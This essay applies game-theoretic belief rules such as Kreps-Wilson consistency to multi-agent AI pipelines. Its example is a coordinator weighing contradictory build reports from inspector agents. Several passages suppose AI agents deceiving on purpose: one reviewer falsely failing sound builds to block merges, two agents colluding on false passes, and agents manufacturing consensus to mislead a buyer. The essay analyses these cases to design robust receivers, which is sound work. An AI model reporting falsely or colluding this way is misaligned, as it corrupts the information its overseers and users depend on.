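# Beliefs after contradictory messages in multi-agent AI: Kreps-Wilson consistency and the isolated-error assumption

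## The problem of a message that should not occur

Multi-agent AI systems split a task among several programs, called agents, most of which now run on large language models. The agents send one another messages and act on them. Sometimes an agent gets messages that cannot all be true if every other agent is working as expected. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other parties do, has exact rules for what to believe then. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the best-known rule, and several others treat a departure from expected behaviour as a single, isolated event. Whether any of these rules suits language models depends on how the models fail, and in particular on how often several fail together.

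In a small example, three agents, A, B and C, each inspect a new build of a program and report "pass" or "fail" to a coordinator, which merges the build into the product or holds it back. Nine builds in ten are sound. Each inspector can see whether the build is sound and reports what it sees, so the coordinator expects three passes or three fails, but it receives "pass" from A and B and "fail" from C.

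The coordinator's payoff is 1 for merging a sound build, −4 for merging a broken one, and 0 for holding either way. It should therefore merge if it assigns a broken build a probability below one in five. The question is what probability it should assign after these three reports. A, B and C are the *sources*, the agents that send messages, and the coordinator is the *receiver*, the agent that forms a belief and acts. A *deviation* is any departure by a source from its expected behaviour, whether by error or on purpose.

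Real pipelines look much like this. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised AI reviewers that report to a coordinator, which can approve a code change or block its merge. The system completed 131,246 review runs in its first 30 days. Unlike A, B and C, which all answer the same question, Cloudflare's reviewers look for different things, so a complaint from the security reviewer does not necessarily contradict silence from the others.

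Language-model agents contradict one another for ordinary reasons. Each works from its own context (the text in front of it), and two contexts can hold different facts. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes two agents that return different revenue figures for the same company and year. Agents also invent facts and make reasoning mistakes, then pass these errors on in their messages. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five benchmarks and found that receivers gave up 297 of the 2,667 answers they had gotten right alone, about 11%, after reading another agent's message.

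### The example as a game

A game, in the sense of Bonanno (2015), is a situation in which the decisions of two or more players jointly determine the outcome. The players may be people, firms or artificial agents. The inspectors and the coordinator play a game with hidden information, because the inspectors know the state of the build and the coordinator does not. Vida, Honryo and Āzacis (2026) study the general form in *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games*, in which several senders who know the same fact each send a signal at the same time, and one receiver acts on the signals.

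A *strategy* is a complete plan, with an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. C's strategy is to report "pass" on a sound build and "fail" on a broken one. The coordinator's strategy must include an action for each of the eight combinations of reports, including the six it never expects.

An *information set* collects the situations that a player cannot tell apart when it moves. After pass, pass, fail, the coordinator's information set contains two situations: either the build is sound and C's report is false, or the build is broken and the reports of A and B are both false. The coordinator's *belief* is the probability it gives to each. The theory only requires beliefs in the sense used by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, which is evidence-based commitments that guide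 what a system does next. It does not require a language model to believe things as a person does.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. An *assessment* is a set of strategies together with the beliefs at every information set.

### Zero divided by zero

When a player expects to reach an information set, Bayes' rule supplies the belief by dividing the probability of one way of reaching the set by the total probability of reaching it. In a simple example from Bonanno's textbook, one player chooses action *a* with probability 1/8 and action *b* with probability 3/8, and a second player learns only that the choice was one of these two. The second player should assign *a* a probability of (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4.

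For the coordinator the same calculation runs:

P(broken | pass, pass, fail) = (0 × 0.1) / (0 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) = 0/0

Truthful inspectors never produce these reports, whether the build is sound or broken, so the fraction is undefined. Bayes' rule is therefore compatible with any probability between 0 and 1, and it does not require the coordinator to return to the one-in-ten chance it started from.

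An *off-path message* is a message or combination of messages that has probability zero if every source follows its expected strategy. In the example, only the combination is off-path. "Fail" is a normal report from C, and "pass" is a normal report from A and B, so no single report shows which source deviated.

No inspector is infallible, so the true probability was never zero. With small error rates in place, Bayes' rule works again, but its answer depends on the rates chosen and, above all, on whether A's errors are independent of B's. Theorists use the term *trembles* for small probabilities that a player takes an action its strategy excludes. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, notes how hard it can be to say why one tremble should be more common than another. Kreps and Wilson's *consistency* requires beliefs to be the limit of Bayesian beliefs as independent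 trembles shrink to zero.

### Why beliefs about impossible messages matter

The coordinator's belief about contradictory reports matters even if such reports never arrive. That belief determines how the coordinator would respond, and the response determines what a source could gain by sending a false report.

Suppose C's developers rewarded it in training for finding defects that stop a merge, so that C does better whenever the coordinator holds a build, and suppose the coordinator would take a lone "fail" as proof of a broken build. C can then stop any sound build by reporting "fail", so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium, and the coordinator loses the information it was relying on. If the coordinator would instead attribute a lone "fail" to an error by C, it merges anyway, C gains nothing from the false report, and truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. The two cases differ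 only in what the coordinator believes after a combination of reports that never occurs in the truthful equilibrium.

The forgiving belief is also vulnerable to collusion. If A and B both do better when builds go through, they can report "pass" together on a broken build, making C's honest "fail" look like the mistake. The definition of equilibrium does not rule this out, because it considers only changes of strategy by one player at a time.

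Rasmusen describes an equilibrium that depends on such a belief. An incumbent firm faces a possible entrant, which is weak or strong with equal probability. Colluding with an entrant earns the incumbent 50. Fighting earns it 60 against a weak entrant and nothing against a strong one. In one equilibrium, every entrant comes in and the incumbent colludes, since fighting would earn only 30 on average. In another, no entrant comes in, because the incumbent would fight. It would believe that any entrant was weak with probability 0.9, which makes fighting worth 54 on average. Since entry never happens, the incumbent never sees evidence that could correct this belief. Rasmusen finds the belief implausible, since there is no clear reason for weak firms to enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, but it is consistent with Bayes' rule. If the incumbent still considered the two types equally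 likely after seeing entry, it would collude, and entrants would no longer be deterred.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) ran laboratory games in which two senders informed one receiver. They found that how much information got through depended partly on how the design specified out-of-equilibrium beliefs.

### Three explanations for pass, pass, fail

The coordinator's belief should depend on what sort of accident, or plot, could have produced the reports.

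Suppose the inspectors' errors are unrelated, and each inspector reports wrongly on one build in a hundred. A sound build then yields pass, pass, fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.0098, because only one inspector has to err. A broken build yields it with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001, because two have to err. These reports are therefore 99 times as likely to come from a sound build as from a broken one. Since sound builds were already nine times as common, the chance that this build is broken drops to about one in 900. The coordinator should merge, with more confidence than it had before any report came in.

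A *shared fault* is an unintended error that affects several sources at once because they rely on the same thing, such as a model or a document. If A and B run on one model, a defect that the model cannot detect gets past both, so a single fault produces two false reports. If this happens on one in a hundred broken builds and C is as reliable as before, the chance that the build is broken after all three reports is about one in ten, the same as before them. If it happens on one in twenty broken builds, the chance is above one in three, and the coordinator should hold. If the fault also affected C, all three sources would report a pass and the coordinator would see no contradiction.

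Common causes of error are easy to find in real designs. Cloudflare's reviewers all read the same background file on the code change, because a separate copy for each of seven reviewers would have multiplied that part of the cost by seven. Every reviewer's prompt also includes the same set of rules. A mistake in the background file or the rules can therefore reach every reviewer. Sharing a model may also lead to shared errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among agents and found more failures to recover from an error in teams that used a single model than in mixed teams. They suggest that copies of a model share blind spots. They infer this from the kinds of failure they saw, and it does not show how often two copies err on the same item.

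In *coordinated deception*, several sources send false messages that serve a common aim. An error rate does not predict how often this happens, because the sources lie when it helps them. If A and B want merges, they have no reason to lie about a sound build, so their false reports are about broken builds, where they do harm. Li and colleagues call this pattern manufactured consensus. In their example, a seller controls a group of agents that bid and comment in an online auction, and a genuine buyer concludes that the item must be valuable because so many separate participants seem to want it. They argue that this could happen but do not measure how often it does. Their argument shows that the coordinator would need to know whether the two passes are two pieces of evidence or one piece sent twice.

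A lie by C alone belongs with the single errors when one counts deviations. It differs in what it foretells about C's next report.

### Three senses of "isolated"

The *isolated-error assumption* is that one deviation gives no information about other sources, other recipients or later messages. These are three claims, and a receiver can be right to accept one even when another is false.

Across sources, the assumption is that C's deviation is not evidence that A or B has deviated too. Vida and colleagues illustrate it with twins who always share a mood and dress to match, in red hoodies when it is good and blue when it is bad. One day their mother sees one twin in blue and the other in green. If she assumes that only one of them has broken the habit, she trusts the blue hoodie and concludes that the mood is bad. She knows which twin deviated because neither ever wears green. The coordinator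 doesn't know which inspector deviated, so it has to count the false reports, of which there is one if the build is sound and two if it is broken. With only two inspectors and one report of each kind, there would be one false report either way, so counting would not show which report was false.

A receiver of an unexpected message must also form a belief about what C sent to everybody else. Suppose C also reports to a release agent, which schedules the finished product for customers. If C garbled a single message, the release agent probably received "pass" as usual. If C misread the build, the release agent received "fail" too and may already be cancelling the release while the coordinator merges. A receiver with *passive beliefs* assumes that the others got the message they were expecting. This is reasonable if the source made an error in sending the message, but doubtful if it misread what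 it was reporting on.

Under the isolated-error assumption, a source that has just deviated will behave as expected from then on. Wolitzky (2024), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, observes that expecting rational play after an apparently irrational move makes sense if the move was a mistake. If the move was a deliberate attempt to influence others, the receiver should look for its purpose and expect later moves to serve it too. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, started from the related worry that it is hard to justify expecting rational behaviour in a part of the game that players can reach only by violating rationality.

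In software, an error can easily be limited to one agent but persist, or affect several agents but only briefly. An outdated file in C's context makes C wrong repeatedly, while A and B stay reliable. A corrupted test log that A and B both read makes both their reports wrong, but it may be gone by the next build.

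## What Kreps-Wilson consistency requires

After pass, pass, fail, the coordinator's calculation ended in 0/0. Kreps and Wilson avoid this with trembles that shrink to zero. Selten (1975) had already used a "trembling hand" in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. His earlier definition of perfect equilibrium still had difficulties in parts of the game that play never reaches.

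### The definition

An assessment consists of a strategy profile σ, which gives the probability of every action at every information set, and a system of beliefs μ. A strategy is *completely mixed* if it gives every available action a positive probability. When all players use completely mixed strategies, play can reach every information set, so Bayes' rule never divides by zero and yields exactly one system of beliefs.

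As Bonanno sets out the definition, an assessment (σ, μ) is *consistent* if there is a sequence of completely mixed strategy profiles σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on such that:

1. the profiles σₙ converge to σ, and
2. the beliefs μₙ that Bayes' rule derives from those profiles converge to μ.

To check whether a belief is consistent, one assigns a small positive probability to each action the strategy profile excludes, computes beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the limit as these probabilities, called trembles, go to zero. The trembles are independent because a strategy profile lists each player's probabilities separately and so cannot represent a joint mistake.

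Consistency requires only that some sequence of trembles support the belief. That sequence need not resemble actual error rates, so a coordinator's belief about its inspectors can be consistent and still badly wrong. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, warn against equating perturbations with mistakes.

A *sequential equilibrium* is a consistent assessment that is also *sequentially rational*, meaning that at every information set, on or off the path, the player's strategy from there on is the best available given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. The coordinator must therefore keep to the one-in-five threshold after pass, pass, fail. Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium.

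In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) apply a version of Kreps-Wilson consistency to a seller who names a price and a buyer who accepts or refuses. Without such a requirement, they note, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades. The buyer can plan to refuse every price, and if the seller responds by never offering a price worth accepting, the buyer never loses by refusing.

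Selten's perfect equilibrium is stricter than Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium. Suppose the coordinator can also merge with a rollback prepared, which yields 1 on a sound build, as an ordinary merge does, but loses only 1 instead of 4 on a broken one. After three passes, a coordinator that expects truthful reports is certain that the build is sound, so it expects the same payoff from either merge, and a sequential equilibrium may contain either. In a perfect equilibrium, the coordinator must prepare the rollback, because its strategy has to remain optimal when the inspectors make mistakes with small probability. As Milchtaich (2026) explains in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, players in a sequential equilibrium consider possible mistakes only at information sets where somebody has evidently deviated already. The example depends on an exact tie in payoffs, and in almost all games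 the two concepts lead to the same outcomes.

### Two sources that disagree

Leave C out for a moment. The coordinator receives "pass" from A and "fail" from B, so one of them is wrong. Let *a* be the probability that A passes a broken build, and *b* the probability that B fails a sound one. With one build in ten broken, Bayes' rule gives:

P(broken | pass, fail) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

The full formula also contains the probabilities of the two true reports, but these tend to one and drop out.

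If A and B tremble at the same rate, *a* and *b* cancel, and the coordinator's belief returns to its initial 0.1. If A's rate is the square of B's, say *a* = e² and *b* = e, the belief approaches 0 as e shrinks, and if B's rate is the square of A's, it approaches 1. Any belief in between is also possible, since *a* can be a fixed multiple of *b*. A multiple of 9 gives a belief of 0.5, and a multiple of 2.25 gives 0.2, the point at which the coordinator should stop merging.

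Consistency therefore permits every belief here, just as Bayes' rule did. The equal-rate answer assumes that an inspector overlooks a real defect exactly as often as it reports an imaginary one, so it is not neutral. If both inspectors are more likely to overlook a real defect than to report an imaginary one, the coordinator should treat their disagreement as evidence of a defect.

Rates such as e, 9e and e² are enough to determine what consistency allows in general. In *Characterizing Consistency with Monomials*, Streufert (2007) proved that an assessment is consistent exactly when it can be supported by trembles that are each a constant times a whole-number power of a single shrinking quantity. The powers determine which explanations keep positive probability in the limit, and the constants determine how that probability is divided among them. Streufert also used the theorem to repair a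 gap in one of Kreps and Wilson's proofs. Their result about the near-equivalence with Selten's concept depended on that proof.

### Three sources: one error or two

With C back, the coordinator has pass, pass, fail. A broken build requires false passes from both A and B, with rates *a* and *b*, and a sound one requires a false fail from C, with rate *c*:

P(broken | pass, pass, fail) = 0.1ab / (0.1ab + 0.9c)

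Let A and B tremble at rate e. The result then depends on C, as the table shows (again leaving out the true reports).

| e | C trembles at rate e | C trembles at rate e² | C trembles at rate e³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 10% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.011% | 10% | 99% |
| limit | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The coordinator ends up certain that C made a mistake if the error rates are equal, but certain that A and B both did if C's error rate is e³. Both beliefs are consistent, and so is any belief in between, because C's error rate can be any fixed multiple of e².

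Consistency favours a single error over two independent ones only if the probabilities of all the mistakes vanish at the same rate, which makes two mistakes far rarer than one. Suppose C compiles the build and reports "fail" only if the compiler stops, while A and B read the code and give an opinion. A false alarm from C could then well be rarer than two oversights. Kreps and Wilson's definition does not determine which kind of pipeline the coordinator is in, so a general preference for the explanation with fewer deviations is a further assumption.

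The formula gives a much clearer answer with actual error rates than with vanishing ones. The coordinator should merge as long as *c* is greater than four ninths of *ab*. If A and B each independently pass one in a hundred broken builds, holding is the better choice only if C raises a false alarm on fewer than about one in 22,500 sound builds. So for independent inspectors of roughly similar quality, their error rates justify blaming C, and consistency contributes only the independence of their errors.

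### What consistency does exclude

In Streufert's example, a parent puts identical twin girls to bed, expecting both to be quiet, and then hears giggling. The parent cannot tell whether the first girl giggled, the second, or both. Bayes' rule alone allows the parent to conclude that both giggled, but consistency does not. If the girls giggle with small probabilities *g* and *h*, both giggle with probability about *gh*, which is *h* times the probability that only the first giggles. As *g* and *h* approach zero, the probability that both giggled becomes negligible relative to the probability that only one did, however fast *g* and *h* shrink.

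Pass, pass, fail is different because neither explanation contains the other. One giggling girl is enough to make a noise, so the second is superfluous, but a false pass from A alone does not produce the coordinator's reports, and neither does one from B alone. Milchtaich proves the general point: every consistent belief at an information set is a mixture of explanations from which no deviation could be removed. (Milchtaich calls the beliefs that rest on just one such explanation strongly consistent.)

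Not every mixture is allowed, however, and here the independence of the trembles starts to matter. In an example of Milchtaich's, four players each choose L or R, and all four strategies say R. A fifth player learns only how many chose each, and the count shows two L's. There are six possible pairs of deviators. Write p12 for the probability that they were players 1 and 2, and so on. Any consistent belief must satisfy:

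p12 · p34 = p13 · p24 = p14 · p23

To see why, suppose each player trembles independently with its own small probability. The probability that only players 1 and 2 tremble is the product of their tremble probabilities and the probabilities that players 3 and 4 do not tremble. Multiplying this by the probability that only players 3 and 4 tremble gives a product that contains exactly once each player's probability of trembling and each player's probability of not trembling. The other two ways of splitting the four players into pairs give the same product. Since the equality holds for every set of independent trembles, it also holds in the limit.

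Suppose the fifth player thinks that either 1 and 2 colluded or 3 and 4 did, with equal probability. Then p12 · p34 is a quarter while the other two products are zero, so the belief is inconsistent. Both pairs can be likely only if all four players are fairly prone to error, and then mixed pairs such as 1 and 3 would be likely too. Certainty that 1 and 2 deviated is consistent, because it makes all three products zero. A belief that spreads the probability evenly over all six pairs is also consistent.

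For software agents, the excluded belief can be the sensible one. Suppose the four players are inspectors that should all report "pass", with 1 and 2 running on one language model and 3 and 4 on another. The fifth player is a receiver that sees only a count of two fails. If it suspects a defect in one of the two models, it should put most of its probability on the pairs that share a model. But if it treats the two models alike, and the four mixed pairs alike, the equation forces all six probabilities to be one sixth. The same-model pairs then have a total probability of only one third, as if the receiver knew nothing about the models. Correlated trembles within each same-model pair would remove the restriction, but Kreps and Wilson's definition does not allow them.

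### One set of trembles for every receiver

In the original example, the coordinator sees who reported what and has only two explanations to weigh, so the product rule does not constrain its beliefs. But the definition of consistency uses a single sequence of trembles for the whole game, so beliefs at one information set can restrict beliefs at another.

Suppose the release agent sees B's pass and C's fail but not A's report. In the limit, its odds that the build is broken are 0.1b to 0.9c. The coordinator, which also sees A's pass, has odds of 0.1ab to 0.9c. These are the release agent's odds multiplied by *a*, which shrinks to zero. Therefore, in any consistent assessment, if the release agent is undecided, the coordinator must be certain that the build is sound. If the coordinator gives a broken build any positive probability, the release agent must be certain that it is broken.

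The stark result comes from taking the limit as error rates go to zero, and the same relation is much milder with real error rates. If A passes one broken build in a hundred, its report that a build passed lowers the odds that the build is broken by a factor of about a hundred, which can still leave some doubt on both sides.

In a numerical example from Bonanno, one player considers two unexpected moves equally likely to have happened. Another player, whose information set follows the same two moves and one further tremble common to both, considers one of them twice as likely as the other. Either belief would be consistent by itself, but the two together are not, because any sequence of trembles that makes the ratio of the two moves' probabilities one at the first player's information set also makes it one at the second's.

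The shared sequence also means that all players rank deviations the same way. Two receivers with the same information must hold the same belief, as Myerson and Reny also find in extending the theory to infinite games. This is a strong requirement for events that never happen. Agents that meet regularly can learn to agree about what usually occurs, but a coordinator and a release agent from different developers have had no occasion to agree on whether C's false alarms are rarer than double oversights by A and B. Milchtaich makes the related objection that the standard theory treats an equilibrium as a self-sustaining convention, but beliefs at information sets that play never reaches are neither self-sustaining nor a convention.

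### Doubts about the definition

Kreps and Wilson admitted to "some doubts of our own concerning what 'ought' to be the definition" of consistency, in a passage quoted in Bonanno's *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (2010). They tried to give the condition a more intuitive basis, but Bonanno recounts that Kreps and Ramey, in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987), found that the attempt failed. Osborne and Rubinstein called consistency "a rather opaque technical assumption" in their 1994 textbook.

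Consistency can also be hard to check in practice. One sequence of trembles is enough to show that an assessment is consistent, but showing that it is inconsistent requires ruling out every possible sequence. Watson, an economist at UC San Diego, observes that practitioners rarely use either Selten's concept or Kreps and Wilson's, partly because constructing the sequences is cumbersome and partly because some applications need a wider range of beliefs.

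Bonanno has tried to replace the limits with something easier to interpret, the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985 (AGM for short). The theory concerns how a reasoner should change its beliefs on learning something it had thought false. In Bonanno's version, a player ranks all possible histories of the game by plausibility, and after a surprise it believes the most plausible histories that fit what it has seen. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, shows that four conditions on such rankings determine which histories a consistent belief can regard as possible:

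- All players share one ranking.
- Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible.
- At every information set some action, namely an expected one, leaves plausibility unchanged, and it does so in every situation the player might be in.
- One can score the histories with whole numbers, higher for less plausible ones, so that each action adds the same amount in every situation within its information set.

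In the three-source example, if every false report adds one point, a sound build with C in error scores one and a broken build with A and B in error scores two, so the coordinator believes the build is sound. If C's false alarm instead adds three points, the broken build has the lower score. If it adds two, the scores are equal and both explanations survive. The three columns of the table show these cases, with the powers of e as points.

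The first three conditions are recognisable as constraints on belief, but the fourth reintroduces independence. B does not know what A has reported, so B's false pass must add the same number of points whether or not A has made the same mistake. This is wrong if A and B share a model, because once the model has missed a defect for A, missing it again for B adds little surprise.

Without the fourth condition, a plausibility ranking is flexible enough to place the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} above all the mixed pairs in the four-player example, as a receiver who suspects one of two models needs. Bonanno calls assessments that fit a ranking without this condition *AGM-consistent* and presents AGM-consistency as a generalisation of Kreps and Wilson's condition. However, the ranking alone does not determine how much probability each of the top explanations gets.

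### Players who disagree, or blame chance

An equilibrium concept can also drop the demand for a shared ranking. Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, defines one called *quasi-sequential equilibrium*. Strategies must still be sequentially rational and each player's beliefs must come from vanishing trembles, but each player may have its own sequence of trembles. The coordinator can then believe C's false alarms are about as rare as double oversights by A and B, while the release agent believes they are about as common as single oversights by B. Both can be in doubt about the same build, which consistency forbids.

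Disagreement of this kind can change what players do. One of Salcedo's examples adds two actions for each player to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. A mediator decides who moves first and privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator can sustain cooperation only if each player would punish a defector, and with the example's payoffs, the necessary punishments are rational only if the players disagree about the order in which they moved. Both players defect in a sequential equilibrium, which rules out the required disagreement, but cooperation becomes possible in a quasi-sequential equilibrium, which allows it.

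Salcedo's second change is to let chance have moves of probability zero. Kreps and Wilson assumed, for simplicity, that every chance event in the game has positive probability. Under that assumption, a surprising message must result from a player's deviation, because the calculation already includes everything chance could do. With Salcedo's change, a player who sees an event of probability zero may conclude that chance made such a move and that nobody deviated. More recently, Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, uses zero-probability moves by chance at the start of a game to study when a player's possible reputation changes the predictions.

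Suppose A and B both read a test log, while C tests the build directly. If the log is corrupted so that a broken build looks sound, A and B follow their strategies when they report "pass", so neither has deviated. The coordinator's belief therefore depends on the probability of a corrupted log in the game.

If that probability is positive, however small, and the inspectors never err, "pass, pass, fail" is no longer off-path. Bayes' rule then applies directly, and the coordinator must be certain that the build is broken. Trembles by C don't change this, because their probability shrinks to zero while the first probability stays fixed. Myerson and Reny give the same reason why Kreps and Wilson did not need to perturb chance in finite games.

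If the log's probability of corruption is zero but chance may tremble, let *n* be the rate at which chance corrupts the log. Ignoring the case where A and B make separate errors, the coordinator's belief that the build is broken is 0.1n / (0.1n + 0.9c). This is the formula for two sources that disagree, with the log replacing A. If n and c are equal, the belief is again 0.1, whereas it was zero when the three inspectors trembled independently at equal rates.

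## Rules that treat a deviation as isolated

Under consistency, the coordinator can blame either C or both A and B when the reports are pass, pass, fail. Economists often need a sharper prediction, so they add an assumption that deviations are isolated. Some versions limit how many sources may have deviated, one forbids only deviations that aren't needed to explain the messages, and others concern what a source that sent one odd message told everybody else. A receiver can accept one of these rules and reject the rest.

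### One deviator rather than two

The rule about the number of sources comes from industrial economics. *Oligopoly Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1991) studies established firms that know whether industry costs are low or high, and a newcomer that does not. The newcomer sees each firm's price before deciding whether to enter. The firms want to keep it out by making the market look unprofitable, but with two firms, neither can produce a misleading pair of prices alone. Bagwell and Ramey found that the firms cannot coordinate such a deception.

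Vida and colleagues give a numerical example. If the newcomer already knew the costs, both firms would charge 2 when costs are low and 3 when they are high. There is also an equilibrium in which high-cost firms charge 2.8 and 2.9. Firm 1 could then earn slightly more by raising its price from 2.8 to 2.95, and only the newcomer's reaction deters it. On seeing 2.95 and 2.9, the newcomer concludes that costs are low and enters at full strength.

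That conclusion requires two deviations, since both firms should have charged 2 if costs were low. If costs are high, the newcomer expected firm 2's price of 2.9, and only firm 1 has deviated. Bagwell and Ramey's *unprejudiced beliefs* rule out explanations with several deviators when one is enough. A newcomer with such beliefs infers that costs are high and stays out, so firm 1 raises its price and the original outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Among the equilibria in which prices reveal costs, only the one with prices of 2 and 3 remains.

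By the same reasoning, the coordinator should be certain that the build is sound after the reports pass, pass, fail, because only C's report is false if the build is sound.

The formal definition that Vida and colleagues use is narrower than this reasoning. It applies only when the receiver can identify a deviator because one source has sent something it would never send in any state of the world, like the green hoodie in their example of the twins. Suppose C returned "timeout", which no inspector's strategy includes, while A and B reported "pass". The coordinator could then identify C as the deviator, and unprejudiced beliefs would require it to trust the two passes. The definition does not apply to "pass, pass, fail", because each inspector sent a report that it would send in some state.

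Vida and colleagues add that their results still hold if the rule is extended to such cases, and they sketch a version for general games. If explaining a receiver's situation takes at least *k* deviations, the receiver should consider only explanations with exactly *k*. For the messages pass, pass, fail, *k* is one. Vida and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium with such beliefs always exists when *k* is greater than one.

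When all sources answer the same yes-or-no question, choosing the explanation with the fewest deviations amounts to taking a majority vote. The receiver ends up certain, whatever the margin and whatever it believed beforehand. With real error rates, both the margin and the prior belief matter. Suppose sound builds are nine times as common as broken ones, each inspector independently errs one time in ten, and the reports are fail, fail, pass. These reports are nine times as likely from a broken build as from a sound one, so the chance that the build is broken is one half. The coordinator should hold the build whether it believes this or is certain the build is broken. But certainty would also justify throwing the build away, and a probability of one half might not.

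### What the existence proofs establish

A restriction on beliefs can be strong enough to leave some games with no equilibrium. In *Strategic stability of equilibria in multi-sender signaling games*, Vida and Honryo (2021) asked whether unprejudiced beliefs can do this, using *strategic stability*, a demanding standard that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. Roughly, a set of equilibria is stable if every slight perturbation of the players' strategies leaves the game with an equilibrium close to that set. Kreps and Wilson's consistency needs only one sequence of trembles to support a belief, whereas a stable set must withstand all small trembles, including those that make two deviations far rarer than one.

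Vida and Honryo proved that in generic signalling games (all but those with exceptional payoffs) with several senders, unprejudiced beliefs can support every stable outcome. These games always have a stable outcome, so they always have an equilibrium with unprejudiced beliefs, although the players may have to randomise. Vida and colleagues proved a stronger version that adds forward induction, a criterion based on what a deviator could hope to gain.

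The restriction matters most when the senders share the same information. In Vida and Honryo's example, a husband and wife apply to the same firm, and either both are highly productive or neither is. The firm expects an education level of 0 from a low-productivity applicant and 4/3 from a high-productivity one, but the husband shows 1 and the wife 4/3. If the couple is highly productive, only the husband has deviated, but if they are not, both have.

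Consistency still allows the firm to believe the explanation with two deviations, just as it allows the coordinator to blame A and B, because the trembles can make the single deviation rarer than the two together. Vida and Honryo show that consistency rules out such beliefs if every combination of private information is possible, so that some couples are mixed. A wife's 4/3 then requires no deviation by her if she is highly productive, whatever her husband's productivity. If she has low productivity, she must have deviated, which multiplies the probability of that explanation by a factor that shrinks to zero. Every sequential equilibrium of such a game therefore has unprejudiced beliefs.

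The three inspectors are like the matched couple because they all look at the same build. If each inspected its own copy and the copies could differ, "pass, pass, fail" would be an ordinary message and Bayes' rule would apply directly.

These theorems justify unprejudiced beliefs as a way of selecting equilibria, but they give no evidence about how often two sources fail together. The perturbations in strategic stability, like Kreps and Wilson's trembles, affect each player separately. The rule gives a coordinator the right answer only if the coordinator's sources fail independently and no source is so reliable that its failure alone would be rarer than a joint failure of the others.

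### A laboratory test with conflicting prices

*Oligopoly limit-pricing in the lab* (Müller, Spiegel and Yehezkel, 2009) tested the rule on students at Tilburg University, in 14 sessions of 12 participants each. In every round, the software formed groups of two established firms and one newcomer. The established firms chose prices between 30 and 80, in steps of ten, and entry was profitable only if costs were low. If the newcomer knew the costs, both established firms would charge 40 when costs were low and 60 when they were high. Most participants learned to charge these prices even when the newcomer did not know the costs.

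In four of the sessions, newcomers had to decide in advance how they would respond to each of the 21 possible pairs of prices. This gave the researchers answers even for pairs that hardly ever occurred. Under unprejudiced beliefs, a newcomer that sees 50 and 60 should behave as if it had seen 60 and 60, because 60 is the normal high-cost price and the firm that charged 50 is the only deviator. In the second half of these sessions, entry rates were as follows, leaving out participants who ignored prices altogether:

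| Prices | Fewest deviations | Entry rate in the four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | none, if costs are high | 0–26% |
| 50 and 60 | one, if costs are high | 29–46% |
| 30 and 60 | one, if costs are high | 44–85% |
| 40 and 60 | one, whatever the costs | 65–85% |

Newcomers clearly did not treat a single deviation as uninformative. Müller and colleagues conclude that the formal rule fails but its general idea holds, since small departures from the expected prices had small effects on entry. *On the robustness of the full-information separating equilibrium in multi-sender signaling games* (Yehezkel, 2006) bases a weaker restriction on this kind of continuity condition. That restriction would not help the coordinator much, because there is no small departure between "pass" and "fail".

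The newcomers also had good reason not to count deviations. In the sessions where they responded to actual prices and staying out paid relatively well, the pair 50 and 60 appeared in 15% of low-cost rounds and 12% of high-cost rounds during the second half. Two deviations from the low-cost prices were thus slightly more common than one deviation from the high-cost prices. Since low and high costs were equally likely, a newcomer with unprejudiced beliefs would have been certain of high costs on seeing this pair, and wrong more than half the time. Participants explained in a questionnaire afterwards that some low-cost firms were trying to collude on higher prices. Others may have been playing a different equilibrium, in which 50 and 60 are the normal prices whatever the costs.

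The pair 40 and 60 is like one pass and one fail from two inspectors, since either firm could be the only deviator. Both explanations require one deviation, so counting deviations doesn't favor either, but most newcomers entered, as if the firm charging 60 had deviated. The firms' choices support that inference. In the second half of the two advance-decision sessions where staying out paid well, participants chose 60 in 15% of low-cost cases and never chose 40 when costs were high. The newcomers seem to have learned which deviation was more common, although the experiment recorded only their decisions and not their beliefs.

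### No unnecessary deviations

Milchtaich's *strongly consistent* beliefs rest on a more modest idea of simplicity, namely that an explanation should not contain any deviation it could do without. The definition starts with a strategy profile and an information set that play should never reach. One picks some actions that the profile excludes, at most one for each information set, and supposes that the players take these actions for certain while otherwise following the profile. The chosen set of actions is *minimally sufficient* if:

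1. play now reaches the information set with positive probability, and
2. it would not do so if one removed any of the actions from the set.

A belief is strongly consistent if Bayes' rule derives it from a profile modified in this way.

For pass, pass, fail, two sets of deviations are minimally sufficient: C's false "fail" alone, and the false passes of A and B together. The difference in size does not matter. The coordinator therefore has exactly two strongly consistent beliefs, one that the build is certainly sound and one that it is certainly broken.

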